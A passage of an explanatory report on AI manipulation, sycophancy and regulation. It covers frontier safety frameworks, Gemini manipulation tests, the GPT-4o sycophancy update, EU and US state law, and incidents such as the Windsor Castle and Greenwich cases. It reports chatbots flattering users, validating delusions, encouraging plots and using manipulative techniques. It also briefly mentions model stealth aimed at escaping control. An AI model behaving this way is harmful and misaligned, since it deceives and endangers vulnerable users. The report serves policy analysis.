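The framework also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, an American think tank, and recommends "Security Level 2+" for manipulation. This adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups to RAND's second level. The additions may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock searches for intruders. Earlier versions of the framework recommended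 only the second level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at the research organization GovAI.

Google DeepMind does not recommend a higher security level for manipulation because, it says, the harm develops slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. It treats both as reasons to avoid security measures that would substantially slow innovation. Weapons and cyberattacks get the same security level for other reasons. The groups that would gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to be capable of the most sophisticated thefts, and automated defenses can limit cyberattacks. It recommends levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up AI research.

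Much the same considerations support OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind uses them only to decide how strong one safeguard should be, which is more cautious because slow harm can still be very large. Social defenses also work only if somebody notices the campaign, and private chatbot conversations leave no public record for journalists or opponents to find.

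Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. One covers CBRN weapons, and another covers a model's stealth and situational awareness, which could help it escape human control. Manipulation and cyber have no such level, though Google DeepMind says it may add more levels as its understanding of the threats develops.

The alert threshold doesn't fill this gap, because it only warns that severe harm may be close. Suppose criminals used a chatbot to talk several hundred people out of their savings. The losses might be far too small to count as severe, and the model might be far below the alert threshold. A comparable harm from a chemical weapon, however, could fall under the new CBRN level. Even for weapons, the boundary is unclear. The GovAI reviewer points out that Google DeepMind never explains how significant harm differs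 from severe harm in practice.

### What Google DeepMind found when it tested Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the manipulation threshold or come near the alert threshold. The main evidence is a study of 610 people in the UK, recruited online. Some talked with a chatbot that was told to persuade them of a position and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured opinions before and after, and checked whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

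The flashcards stand in for the tools a propagandist already has, so the design resembles an uplift test. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat the flashcards on most measures. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two models.

A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. The chatbot conditions had 421 participants. If they were split evenly between two models, and half of those who talked to the older one signed a petition, the newer model would have to shift that rate by about 14 percentage points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An increase of 5 points would probably go undetected, but it could matter a lot across millions of conversations. The finding that Gemini 3 Pro was well below the alert threshold may still be correct, but the report doesn't give the threshold's value, so outsiders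 can't judge the margin.

Google DeepMind also counted how often the models used manipulative techniques, and Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor. It did so both when testers told it to manipulate people and when they asked it only to help a simulated user make a decision. The company saw no evidence that the extra techniques made the model more effective. It bases its judgment mainly on effectiveness because the threshold concerns deliberate misuse, and someone misusing a model cares whether the manipulation works.

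Because its focus is on capability, the framework also considers only outcomes, such as financial loss, psychological injury or damage to democracy. It leaves out the harm that Akbulut and colleagues see in the process of manipulation, even when it fails. Each generation of a model could therefore use more manipulative techniques than the last without ever approaching the threshold, as long as people didn't act on them.

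The company has since put more work into the assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about 15 pages to assessing harmful manipulation, compared with 12 for CBRN and 7 for cybersecurity. Its part on safeguards against misuse has sections on cybersecurity and CBRN but none on manipulation. Other developers now assess the risk too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation with CBRN and cybersecurity among the "dual-use" capabilities (those with both good and bad uses) that xAI tests.

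### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that sets out one way to comply. The code names four systemic risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation.

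The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort the behavior or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The definition specifically mentions influence over several turns of conversation and influence that people don't know about or can't reasonably detect. According to the code, such manipulation could damage democratic processes and fundamental rights.

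Unlike Google DeepMind's threshold, this definition expressly covers a small number of victims if they are important enough, such as a finance minister or a general. Both count damage to democracy, so a stolen election could qualify under either even if nobody dies or loses money. The code requires signatories to define measurable tiers, based at least partly on capability, for each of the four named risks, including manipulation. OpenAI's decision to publish tiers for the other risks but not for manipulation is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

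The word "strategic" limits the definition. In its ordinary sense, it covers a campaign to turn voters against a candidate but not a chatbot that agrees with a frightened man because its training rewarded agreeable answers. The code includes public mental health among its examples of other risks for signatories to consider, so a company could assess widespread harm from sycophancy on that basis, but it would first have to identify the harm as systemic.

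### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, by contrast, bans certain practices whatever the model's general level of ability. The bans have applied since February 2025, and two of them concern manipulation.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only when three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others.

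Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behavior and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use a manipulative technique.

Significant harm is a much lower threshold than severe harm in a safety framework, because a single victim is enough. The act's introductory recitals describe significant harm as a sufficiently important effect on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and add that it may build up over time. A shopping bot that talks a pensioner into remortgaging a house probably meets this threshold, while one that uses guilt to sell someone a $15 subscription probably doesn't.

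In the earlier example, a chatbot agrees with a man that his mother and brother are plotting against him. If he moves out and stops taking the medication his mother collects for him, he has made harmful decisions, and months of worsening delusions could count as significant harm. A lawyer would still have to show that he would have decided differently without the chatbot, which is difficult when he held the belief before the first conversation. If he suffers but does not change his behavior, Article 5 is harder to apply at all, because both prohibitions require a distortion of behavior.

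The meaning of "purposefully" also matters. Under the recitals, a provider need not have intended significant harm, and Article 5 covers systems that have the effect of distorting behavior as well as those that aim to. This favors applying it to a chatbot that learned to flatter users as a by-product of training, but a company could argue that a technique nobody chose is not purposeful. Article 5(1)(b) avoids that dispute, but the man's condition would have to count as a disability, or his circumstances as a qualifying social situation, and his lawyer would have to show that the system exploited it.

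### Manipulation without a manipulator

Google DeepMind classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, which it defines as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's capabilities to cause harm. A terrorist recruiter is a threat actor, as is a government trying to start a riot in a neighboring country. There is no threat actor in the case of the man with the plotting relatives. He wants reassurance, the developer wants a satisfied customer, and the harm comes from his conversation with the model.

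The framework's other category of risk, misalignment, does not cover this case either. Google DeepMind's misalignment provisions concern models that could undermine human control or speed up AI research to a dangerous degree. A chatbot can validate a delusion without concealing anything from its developer and without situational awareness.

Testers simulated a user with no threat actor present by asking Gemini 3 Pro only to help somebody decide, and the model still used manipulative techniques more often than the previous model. Google DeepMind said it would monitor the behavior and explore further safeguards. But no increase in frequency would bring the model to the threshold unless it also made the model better at changing beliefs and behavior in a way that could lead to severe harm.

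Some commercial uses are harder to classify. A company might build a companion app on someone else's model and instruct it to make users feel guilty whenever they try to log off. The company would be deliberately manipulating people, but it would also be a lawful business with paying customers, and most security teams would not think of it as a "threat actor", a term the framework's glossary doesn't define. Under Article 5, it wouldn't matter whether the company was a threat actor, though somebody would still have to show significant harm.

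The safeguards reflect the focus on attackers. Protecting the weights keeps thieves from getting a model that is skilled at manipulation but, like OpenAI's security controls, doesn't protect a customer who is talking to the official version. User verification and tests for jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) are designed for cases where the user is the danger.

Other safeguards on Google DeepMind's list could help ordinary users. Further training can make a model less inclined to agree with everything, and monitoring can identify conversations that are going badly. But Google DeepMind judges safeguards against misuse by considering how likely a threat actor is to get around them. To protect the man who believes his relatives are plotting, the developer would instead have to measure how often the model reinforces a false belief when nobody is trying to get around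 the safeguards.

### The threshold as one part of a safety program

Google DeepMind responds that the framework is limited to severe risks from highly capable models and complements other safety practices that address the remaining risks. The company divides its work on manipulation in a similar way. King notes that its studies measure general manipulative ability, while separate tests cover safeguards against manipulation on subjects such as terrorism and child safety.

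This is a reasonable way to organize the work, because requiring a safety case for every change in a chatbot's tone would delay fixes that users need. Leaving sycophancy out of the framework is not evidence that a company ignores it.

The reply's weakness is that outsiders can see much less of the other work. They can learn from a published threshold which ability the company is watching and which steps must come before a release. For harm to ordinary users, they would need to know what the company measures and how bad a result must be to delay a launch. Even the framework falls short of that standard in places. The GovAI reviewer found that it depends on internal judgment, with outside experts involved only "as needed," and that it doesn't specify who can block a deployment.

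OpenAI makes the same reply when it explains why it excludes persuasion from its framework. The two companies therefore disagree about a propagandist with a highly persuasive model, whom Google DeepMind considers a potential severe risk. They agree that other rules should cover how a chatbot ordinarily behaves toward its own users.

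## The case for treating harmful influence as a product defect

Product safety law is one candidate for those other rules. Plaintiffs' lawyers, some legislators and many researchers on human-AI interaction argue that most harmful influence comes from how a company trained and designed an ordinary product, much as a crash can come from badly designed brakes. These cases, they argue, involve no malicious user and require no exceptional ability.

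Roughly, a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm it caused. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) use a similar test in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. They ask whether an AI companion leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The comparison with a better design matters more here, because a chatbot can do its users some good and still be defective.

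The advocacy group Common Sense Media takes this position in its fact sheet *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), arguing that poor design choices, weak guardrails and too little testing make harm more likely. Eight states made a related claim when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT broke consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

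ELIZA, a therapist chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is the best evidence that influence needs little capability. It only matched patterns in what people typed. Users knew this, yet many felt that it understood them. Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people." *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark in arguing that the chatbot form is itself a design choice. The remark is an observation, not a measurement, but ELIZA would have failed any capability test that a modern developer runs.

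### How training on approval rewards agreement

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a prompt, the developer's reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may reflect accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply.

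People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a signal based on approval pays the model for agreeing. How much this matters depends on the signal's weight. In a simplified version with two signals:

Reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with a colleague, and a model's possible replies are scored for quality and approval (the numbers here are invented). A candid reply, which suggests that the user may have misread the situation, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval. An agreeable reply, which takes the user's side, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward gives approval a weight of w and quality a weight of 1 − w, the candid reply earns more as long as w is below one third. At w = 0.2, the candid reply earns 0.74 and the agreeable reply earns 0.66. At w = 0.4, the candid reply earns 0.68 and the agreeable reply earns 0.72.

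Suppose two teams each propose adding 0.2 to the weight on approval. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, so both changes pass their tests. Together they make the agreeable reply score higher, although nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

### How agreement, memory and long conversations reinforce one another

An agreeable reply does limited damage if the user reads it once and closes the window. The danger grows when other product features prolong the conversation and make the replies seem to come from someone whose opinion matters.

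Chatbots usually give a single, fluent answer, while a search engine shows several sources that may disagree. Ghosh and colleagues describe how people also carry over habits from talking with each other, such as trusting a cooperative partner, even when they know the partner is a machine. Some companies go further and design companion chatbots for what Knox and colleagues call believability, in which users suspend their disbelief about whether the chatbot has feelings and desires.

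Memory carries a belief from one session to the next. If the man in the earlier example told his chatbot on Monday that his mother and brother were plotting against him, the chatbot may bring up the plot as background on Thursday, so that his own suspicion seems to come from another source.

A conversation with a friend ends when the friend gets tired or has to go to work, but a chatbot can always keep talking. Knox and colleagues point out that the relationship has no natural end either. Users of the companion app Replika have described guilt about "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting it, and some companions reportedly reply that they feel hurt or afraid. A company that trains or tunes its product to maximize engagement has little reason to remove this pressure to stay.

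The length of a conversation matters because people can mistake repetition for evidence. Suppose the man starts out 30% sure of the plot and treats each supportive reply as modest, independent evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5. After five replies he is about 76% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not the plot was real, its replies are not evidence, and he should still be 30% sure. Despair can build in the same way if a user says that nobody would miss them and the chatbot keeps replying as if that were true.

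Users report experiences that fit this account. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, analyzed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. When one user described a conflict with a coworker, ChatGPT called the user's feelings completely justified and praised their bravery. The user later decided that they had read too much into things and that the advice would have escalated an imaginary dispute. Another user described a friend with existing mental health problems who, after months of using ChatGPT, was sharing long AI-written texts about alternate realities. Noshin and Sultana searched for posts with words related to sycophancy, so the collection can't show how common such experiences are. The friend might also have become ill without ChatGPT.

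Some steps in this mechanism have more support than others. OpenAI has acknowledged from its own experience that user feedback can favor agreeable replies. The claim that memory, believability and endless conversations then multiply the effect is more speculative. Knox and colleagues present their causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

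OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account from May 2, reports that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company linked this behavior to the risks of emotional over-reliance and harm to mental health.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI concluded that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company didn't publish an experiment that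 removed one change at a time. Still, the explanation is more credible because OpenAI had reason to prefer one that reflected less badly on its methods.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem:

| Check before release | What OpenAI found | Why it didn't stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behavior | Generally good results | None of the tests used to approve a release tracked sycophancy |
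| Safety tests that can block a release | No reported obstacle | They focused mostly on harm by a malicious user |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | OpenAI read approval as a sign of quality |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought that the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

The user trial is the most instructive failure. If training has taught a model to win approval by agreeing, that fault will raise its score on any test that measures approval. OpenAI could have caught the problem only with a measure that did not depend on what users liked, and the closest thing it had was the expert testers' unease.

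OpenAI said the decision to launch was wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior and personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgment and the user trials look good.

For people who favor the defect view, the episode is close to an ideal example. No user was trying to cause harm, OpenAI traced the cause to its own training, and a safer design clearly existed because the company had been running it the week before. OpenAI also withdrew the faulty model within days, which helps those who would keep emotional harm out of severe-risk frameworks. But this fault was blatant enough for the public to notice, and a model that sided with users only slightly too often might stay in service for a year.

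### What a capability threshold would miss

The withdrawn version and its replacement were both GPT-4o, but they differed in their propensity to agree with users. Their ability to write code, explain virology or argue a case was probably similar, so a capability evaluation would have rated them about the same. A developer could have run every test in a frontier safety framework on both versions without learning which was safer for a frightened user.

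Greater capability could even reduce this kind of harm. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a user hasn't slept for days, or that each new suspicion is based on the previous one. It may also be better at inventing reasons why the user is right. Which it does depends largely on what its training rewarded, so the risk can rise or fall from one model to the next even as capability increases.

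Some parts of the mechanism do need capability. ELIZA couldn't have recalled a conversation from last month or discussed somebody's brother in convincing detail. But ordinary chatbots have been able to do both for years, and a capability threshold low enough to cover them would cover nearly every product on the market. A limit on the model's behavior that the developer rechecks after every update would suit this harm better.

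### Counting psychological harm as a safety matter

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have traditionally understood safety as protecting people, property and the environment from physical harm. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding psychological harm for AI systems. Safety engineers already study mental strain, but mostly because a tired or distracted pilot may crash. The paper argues that they should prevent psychological harm for its own sake.

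One argument is based on legal precedent. After social media raised concerns about depression, addiction and eating disorders, governments began to write psychological harm into law. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, for example, defines harm as "physical or psychological." Such laws show that lawmakers can regulate psychological harm, though not that anyone has learned to measure it well. Another argument is that engineers could include psychological harm in the methods they already use, because psychologists have tools for assessing distress.

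One of those methods is the bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Engineers then add controls that might prevent the event and others that might limit the damage. Fearnley and colleagues draw one for a chatbot that produces abusive text, but the method also fits sycophancy. The event would be a chatbot affirming a delusion. One cause would be too much weight on user approval, and the control would be a sycophancy test before release. One consequence would be worsening illness, which the company might limit by ending very long sessions or referring the user to a doctor.

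Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration. They require only that the risk of harm be acceptable, so a chatbot isn't ruled out merely because it irritates someone. But deciding what risk is acceptable is hard. If a chatbot with 500 million users made one in 100,000 of them seriously ill, 5,000 people would be affected, and no industry has an agreed standard for such a figure.

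Suicide and violence are physical harms, so the traditional definition already covers a chatbot that contributes to them. A wider definition also covers the suffering of users who never hurt themselves or anyone else.

Fearnley and colleagues exclude systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. These harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so a safety engineer can't identify and estimate them by examining a system. Including them would also stretch "safety" to cover almost anything undesirable about AI. They quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares this broader use of the term to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well as injuries.

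The line between psychological and systemic harm is sensible but not sharp. If many teenagers in a town prefer chatbots to each other, a teenager who has never used one may also end up with fewer friends. That psychological harm has a systemic cause, and no test of the chatbot would reveal it. Because this approach stops at psychological harm, it also offers little against a propaganda campaign that mainly damages an election. The thresholds for manipulation remain more relevant to that kind of harm.

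### What companion-chatbot laws require

New York and California passed the first prominent state laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By mid-2026 at least eleven states had such laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York and California have since enacted much more demanding laws that address more of the mechanism described above.

| Subject | New York, 2025 law | California SB 243 (2025) | California SB 1119 (2026) | New York S. 9051 (2026) |
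|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | November 2025 | January 2026 | July 2027 for most duties | January 2027 |
| Main beneficiaries | All users | All users, with added duties toward known minors | Minors | Minors |
| Agreement | No rule | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | Ban on flattery or sycophancy |
| Memory | No rule | No rule | Off by default, with some leeway at 16 and 17 | Ban on using personal matters from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago |
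| Humanlike presentation | Notice at the start and every three hours | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Reasonable measures against claims of consciousness or emotion | Ban on suggesting that it is human, alive or feels human emotions |
| Long conversations | No limit | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day | No time limit, but a ban on putting engagement above safeguards |
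| Suicide and self-harm | Detection and referral to crisis services | Published protocol with referral to crisis services | Referral, plus a parent alert or direct helpline access if the threat is imminent | Ban on promoting or facilitating either |

The 2025 laws mostly require disclosure and a response to a crisis. The man who believes his relatives are plotting against him already knows he isn't talking to a human, so a reminder would do little for him. The crisis rules don't cover his case because they apply to suicide and self-harm, not to delusions about other people.

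The laws also differ in which systems they cover. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines a companion as a system that remembers past interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems designed and marketed primarily for research, technical help or efficiency, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that its product is exempt. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs over multiple interactions, which probably includes an assistant like ChatGPT. It also lets an injured person sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

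Laws in Washington and Oregon that take effect in January 2027 shift from requiring disclosure toward regulating how chatbots are designed. Oregon's law requires companies to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes Washington's restrictions on "manipulative engagement techniques," such as asking a minor to buy something to keep the relationship going.

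California's SB 1119, named Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, goes further. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special understanding of the child, or discouraging breaks. Only a parent can change the default limits on memory and time.

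The law also requires companies to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified chatbot that children can use before they release it. The assessment covers severe psychological harm, but only harm that is reasonably foreseeable for "a reasonable child," a standard that could overlook the children most at risk. An update like GPT-4o's would need an assessment if it "materially changes" how the chatbot works or performs. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so a company in the same position might conclude that its update didn't need an assessment.

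SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, but its replacements don't start until July 2027. If the deletion takes effect in January, when new California laws normally do, those protections will lapse for six months unless another law provides them.

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, with exceptions for narrow business uses. It bans flattery or sycophancy without defining either term or exempting harmless praise. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. It is unclear whether each flattering reply would count as a separate violation, but if so, 1,000 of them could cost a company $25 million.

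The memory rule could backfire because it bars the chatbot from using information about a minor's mental health from any earlier session. If a child mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday night, the wording appears to forbid the chatbot from taking them into account on Tuesday. California's memory rule is better because it exempts information necessary for the child's safety.

### Warmth, content and choice

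Many people like a chatbot because it is kind to them. In its analysis *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary accepts that companion chatbots can give support and comfort, and Knox and colleagues think they might improve well-being and even relationships with other people. Someone grieving at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and a chatbot that coldly corrected them would be a worse product.

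Defenders of the defect view can reply that a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but training may not separate the two neatly. OpenAI observed that attempts to make a model supportive can have unintended side effects, and a company that trains hard against flattery may get a curt model. Knox and colleagues' test of harm doesn't settle how far such training should go. It doesn't count a failure to help as harm or weigh one person's injury against another's benefit, and a regulator has to do both.

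New York's law shows the difficulty. It bans unprompted questions about a minor's emotions that go beyond a direct response, so a homework assistant that asked an obviously upset child whether they were all right might break it. The Business Council of New York State opposed the bill in a memo, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that it would cover educational and general-purpose tools that benefit minors.

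A chatbot's design is also hard to separate from its content. Unlike brakes, a chatbot mainly produces words, so a rule against sycophancy is partly a rule about content. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, told the Associated Press that New York's terms leave it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

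The objection is weak for features that a regulator can describe without reading a conversation, such as session limits, notifications and memory, but much stronger for flattery. Even so, a company can measure a model's tendency to flatter across thousands of test conversations, and the GPT-4o update changed that tendency without anyone at OpenAI choosing a particular sentence. A rule about how often a model validates false beliefs would be closer to a product standard than one that makes each compliment a violation.

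The remaining objection is that adults are free to choose products that are bad for them. Most people who enjoy a flattering chatbot probably come to no harm, and legislators have mostly respected adults' choice by limiting the strictest rules to minors. But giving people what they ask for in the moment can work against what they want for themselves. Knox and colleagues compare this to offering a cigarette to a smoker who wants one now but also wants to quit.

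GPT-4o's users also didn't choose its update. OpenAI didn't announce it in advance, so people who had chosen one product found themselves talking to another. The company later promised users more control, including several personalities. That helps a user who finds flattery annoying, but someone who is losing touch with reality may pick the personality that agrees most. A defect standard could leave adults free to choose a more flattering chatbot while still holding the company responsible for the default, which many users never change.

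## The case that the two channels cannot be separated

The positions above all assume that somebody can tell which channel a harm came through. An opposing view is that real conversations mix information with encouragement, sometimes in a single reply, so rules that sort harms by channel will misclassify many of them. Plaintiffs' lawyers often describe their cases as involving both. One suit from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT first reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a plan to kill him.

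Two questions help test this view on a given case: whether the person would have attempted the act without the chatbot, and whether the attempt would have had the same result, including the same number of victims. Influence mainly affects the answer to the first question, and uplift the answer to the second. The table gives the answers that the public evidence seems to support, but most are guesses.

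| Case | Basis for what the chatbot did | Attempt without it? | Same result without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Court findings after a guilty plea | Probably | Perhaps not, because its words helped to stop him |
| Greenwich killing, 2025 | Videos the killer posted, and a lawsuit | Unknown | Probably, if he made the attempt |
| Las Vegas explosion, 2025 | Police account of his ChatGPT use | Probably | Probably |
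| Florida State University shooting, 2025 | Officials' account of the chat logs; OpenAI denies responsibility | Probably | Unknown |
| British Columbia shooting, 2026 | A news report and a lawsuit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Raine v. OpenAI, 2025 | A lawsuit | Unknown | Unknown |
| North Carolina suit, 2026 | A lawsuit with screenshots | Unknown, and no court has found that an attempt took place | Unknown |

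### Two cases near the influence pole

On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offenses, and the judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, starting in a secure hospital. For about three weeks before the arrest, he had exchanged long messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the Replika app.

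The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea of killing the Queen. Hilliard (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, found that Chail had the idea earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. He had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on November 9, before joining Replika on December 2.

But it may have strengthened his resolve. Three days after joining, Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. When he later asked whether he could go after his target sooner than planned, it reassured him that this would be all right. He told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he had been psychotic, but one who treated him and one whom the prosecution had instructed both thought the chatbot might have encouraged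 him.

Sarai had also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told police that he remembered those words while hiding in the castle grounds, realized he was not a killer, and walked up to an officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* cites the case as one in which a companion "actively encouraged assassination plots", which is a fair description of some of the messages. But the chatbot influenced Chail in both directions, and its influence toward stopping may have been what mattered on the day.

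The second case looks a lot like the earlier example of the man who thinks his family is plotting against him. Police said that Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him and that he could trust only the chatbot (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’*).

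Videos that Soelberg posted support part of the estate's account. In hours of footage, he scrolls through chats in which ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and agrees that people are conspiring against him. The public chats contain no conversation about killing anyone. In its statement at the time, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the claims.

It is unclear whether Soelberg would have attacked his mother without ChatGPT. His troubles began well before ChatGPT existed. Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions* reports that police arrested him in 2019 after someone rammed a car into parked cars, one of whose owners had a protection order against him. But that history does not explain why his mother became the target, which the estate blames on ChatGPT. The role of uplift is easier to judge.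 It probably contributed nothing, because nothing in the public record suggests that he needed technical help.

### Las Vegas and the size of the uplift

On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier, shot himself inside a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack, asking about explosives, ammunition and fireworks law (Fortune, 2025). The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called this a "game-changer," and MPR News (2025) quotes him as saying it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which ChatGPT helped someone build a device.

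His motive seems unrelated to the chatbot. He left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call" about the country's troubles. Of these cases, this one is the closest to pure capability uplift.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, however, ChatGPT added almost nothing to what Livelsberger could already do. The company told CBS News that ChatGPT had repeated information already public on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. Livelsberger was also a Green Beret who had deployed twice to Afghanistan, so he started with far more skill than a novice. McMahill and OpenAI can both be right, because McMahill was describing the tool Livelsberger used and OpenAI was describing the tools he could have used instead.

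The outcome doesn't suggest that the chatbot helped much either. Seven people had minor injuries and the hotel had almost no damage, according to an earlier report in Fortune (2025). McMahill thought that Livelsberger had probably planned something worse and that the steel-sided vehicle had absorbed much of the force. So a case can clearly belong to the uplift channel and still involve hardly any uplift. Cases where attackers asked a chatbot for information are only possible cases of uplift, and each one still needs to be compared with what a search engine would have provided.

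### Shootings in Florida and British Columbia

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, has pleaded not guilty to murder. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities say ChatGPT gave Ikner information about timing, location and weapons, and about what draws more media coverage to an attack. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of the company.

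OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources, which would mean little uplift, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity," which would mean no influence.

The questions officials have described are about planning, so Ikner probably already had an attack in mind. He also had a gun within reach. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) reports that, according to investigators, he used his stepmother's former service weapon. A student could probably guess when the middle of campus is busy. Even so, good advice can make an attack that would have happened anyway hurt more people, and nobody has shown whether it did here.

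The answer about media coverage is the best evidence here for the view that the two channels can't be separated. It is factual in form, and OpenAI can describe it that way, but it also makes an attack look more rewarding to someone who wants notoriety. Even without encouraging him, the answer could easily change how he carried out the attack, which would be uplift, and also make him more eager to carry it out, which would be influence.

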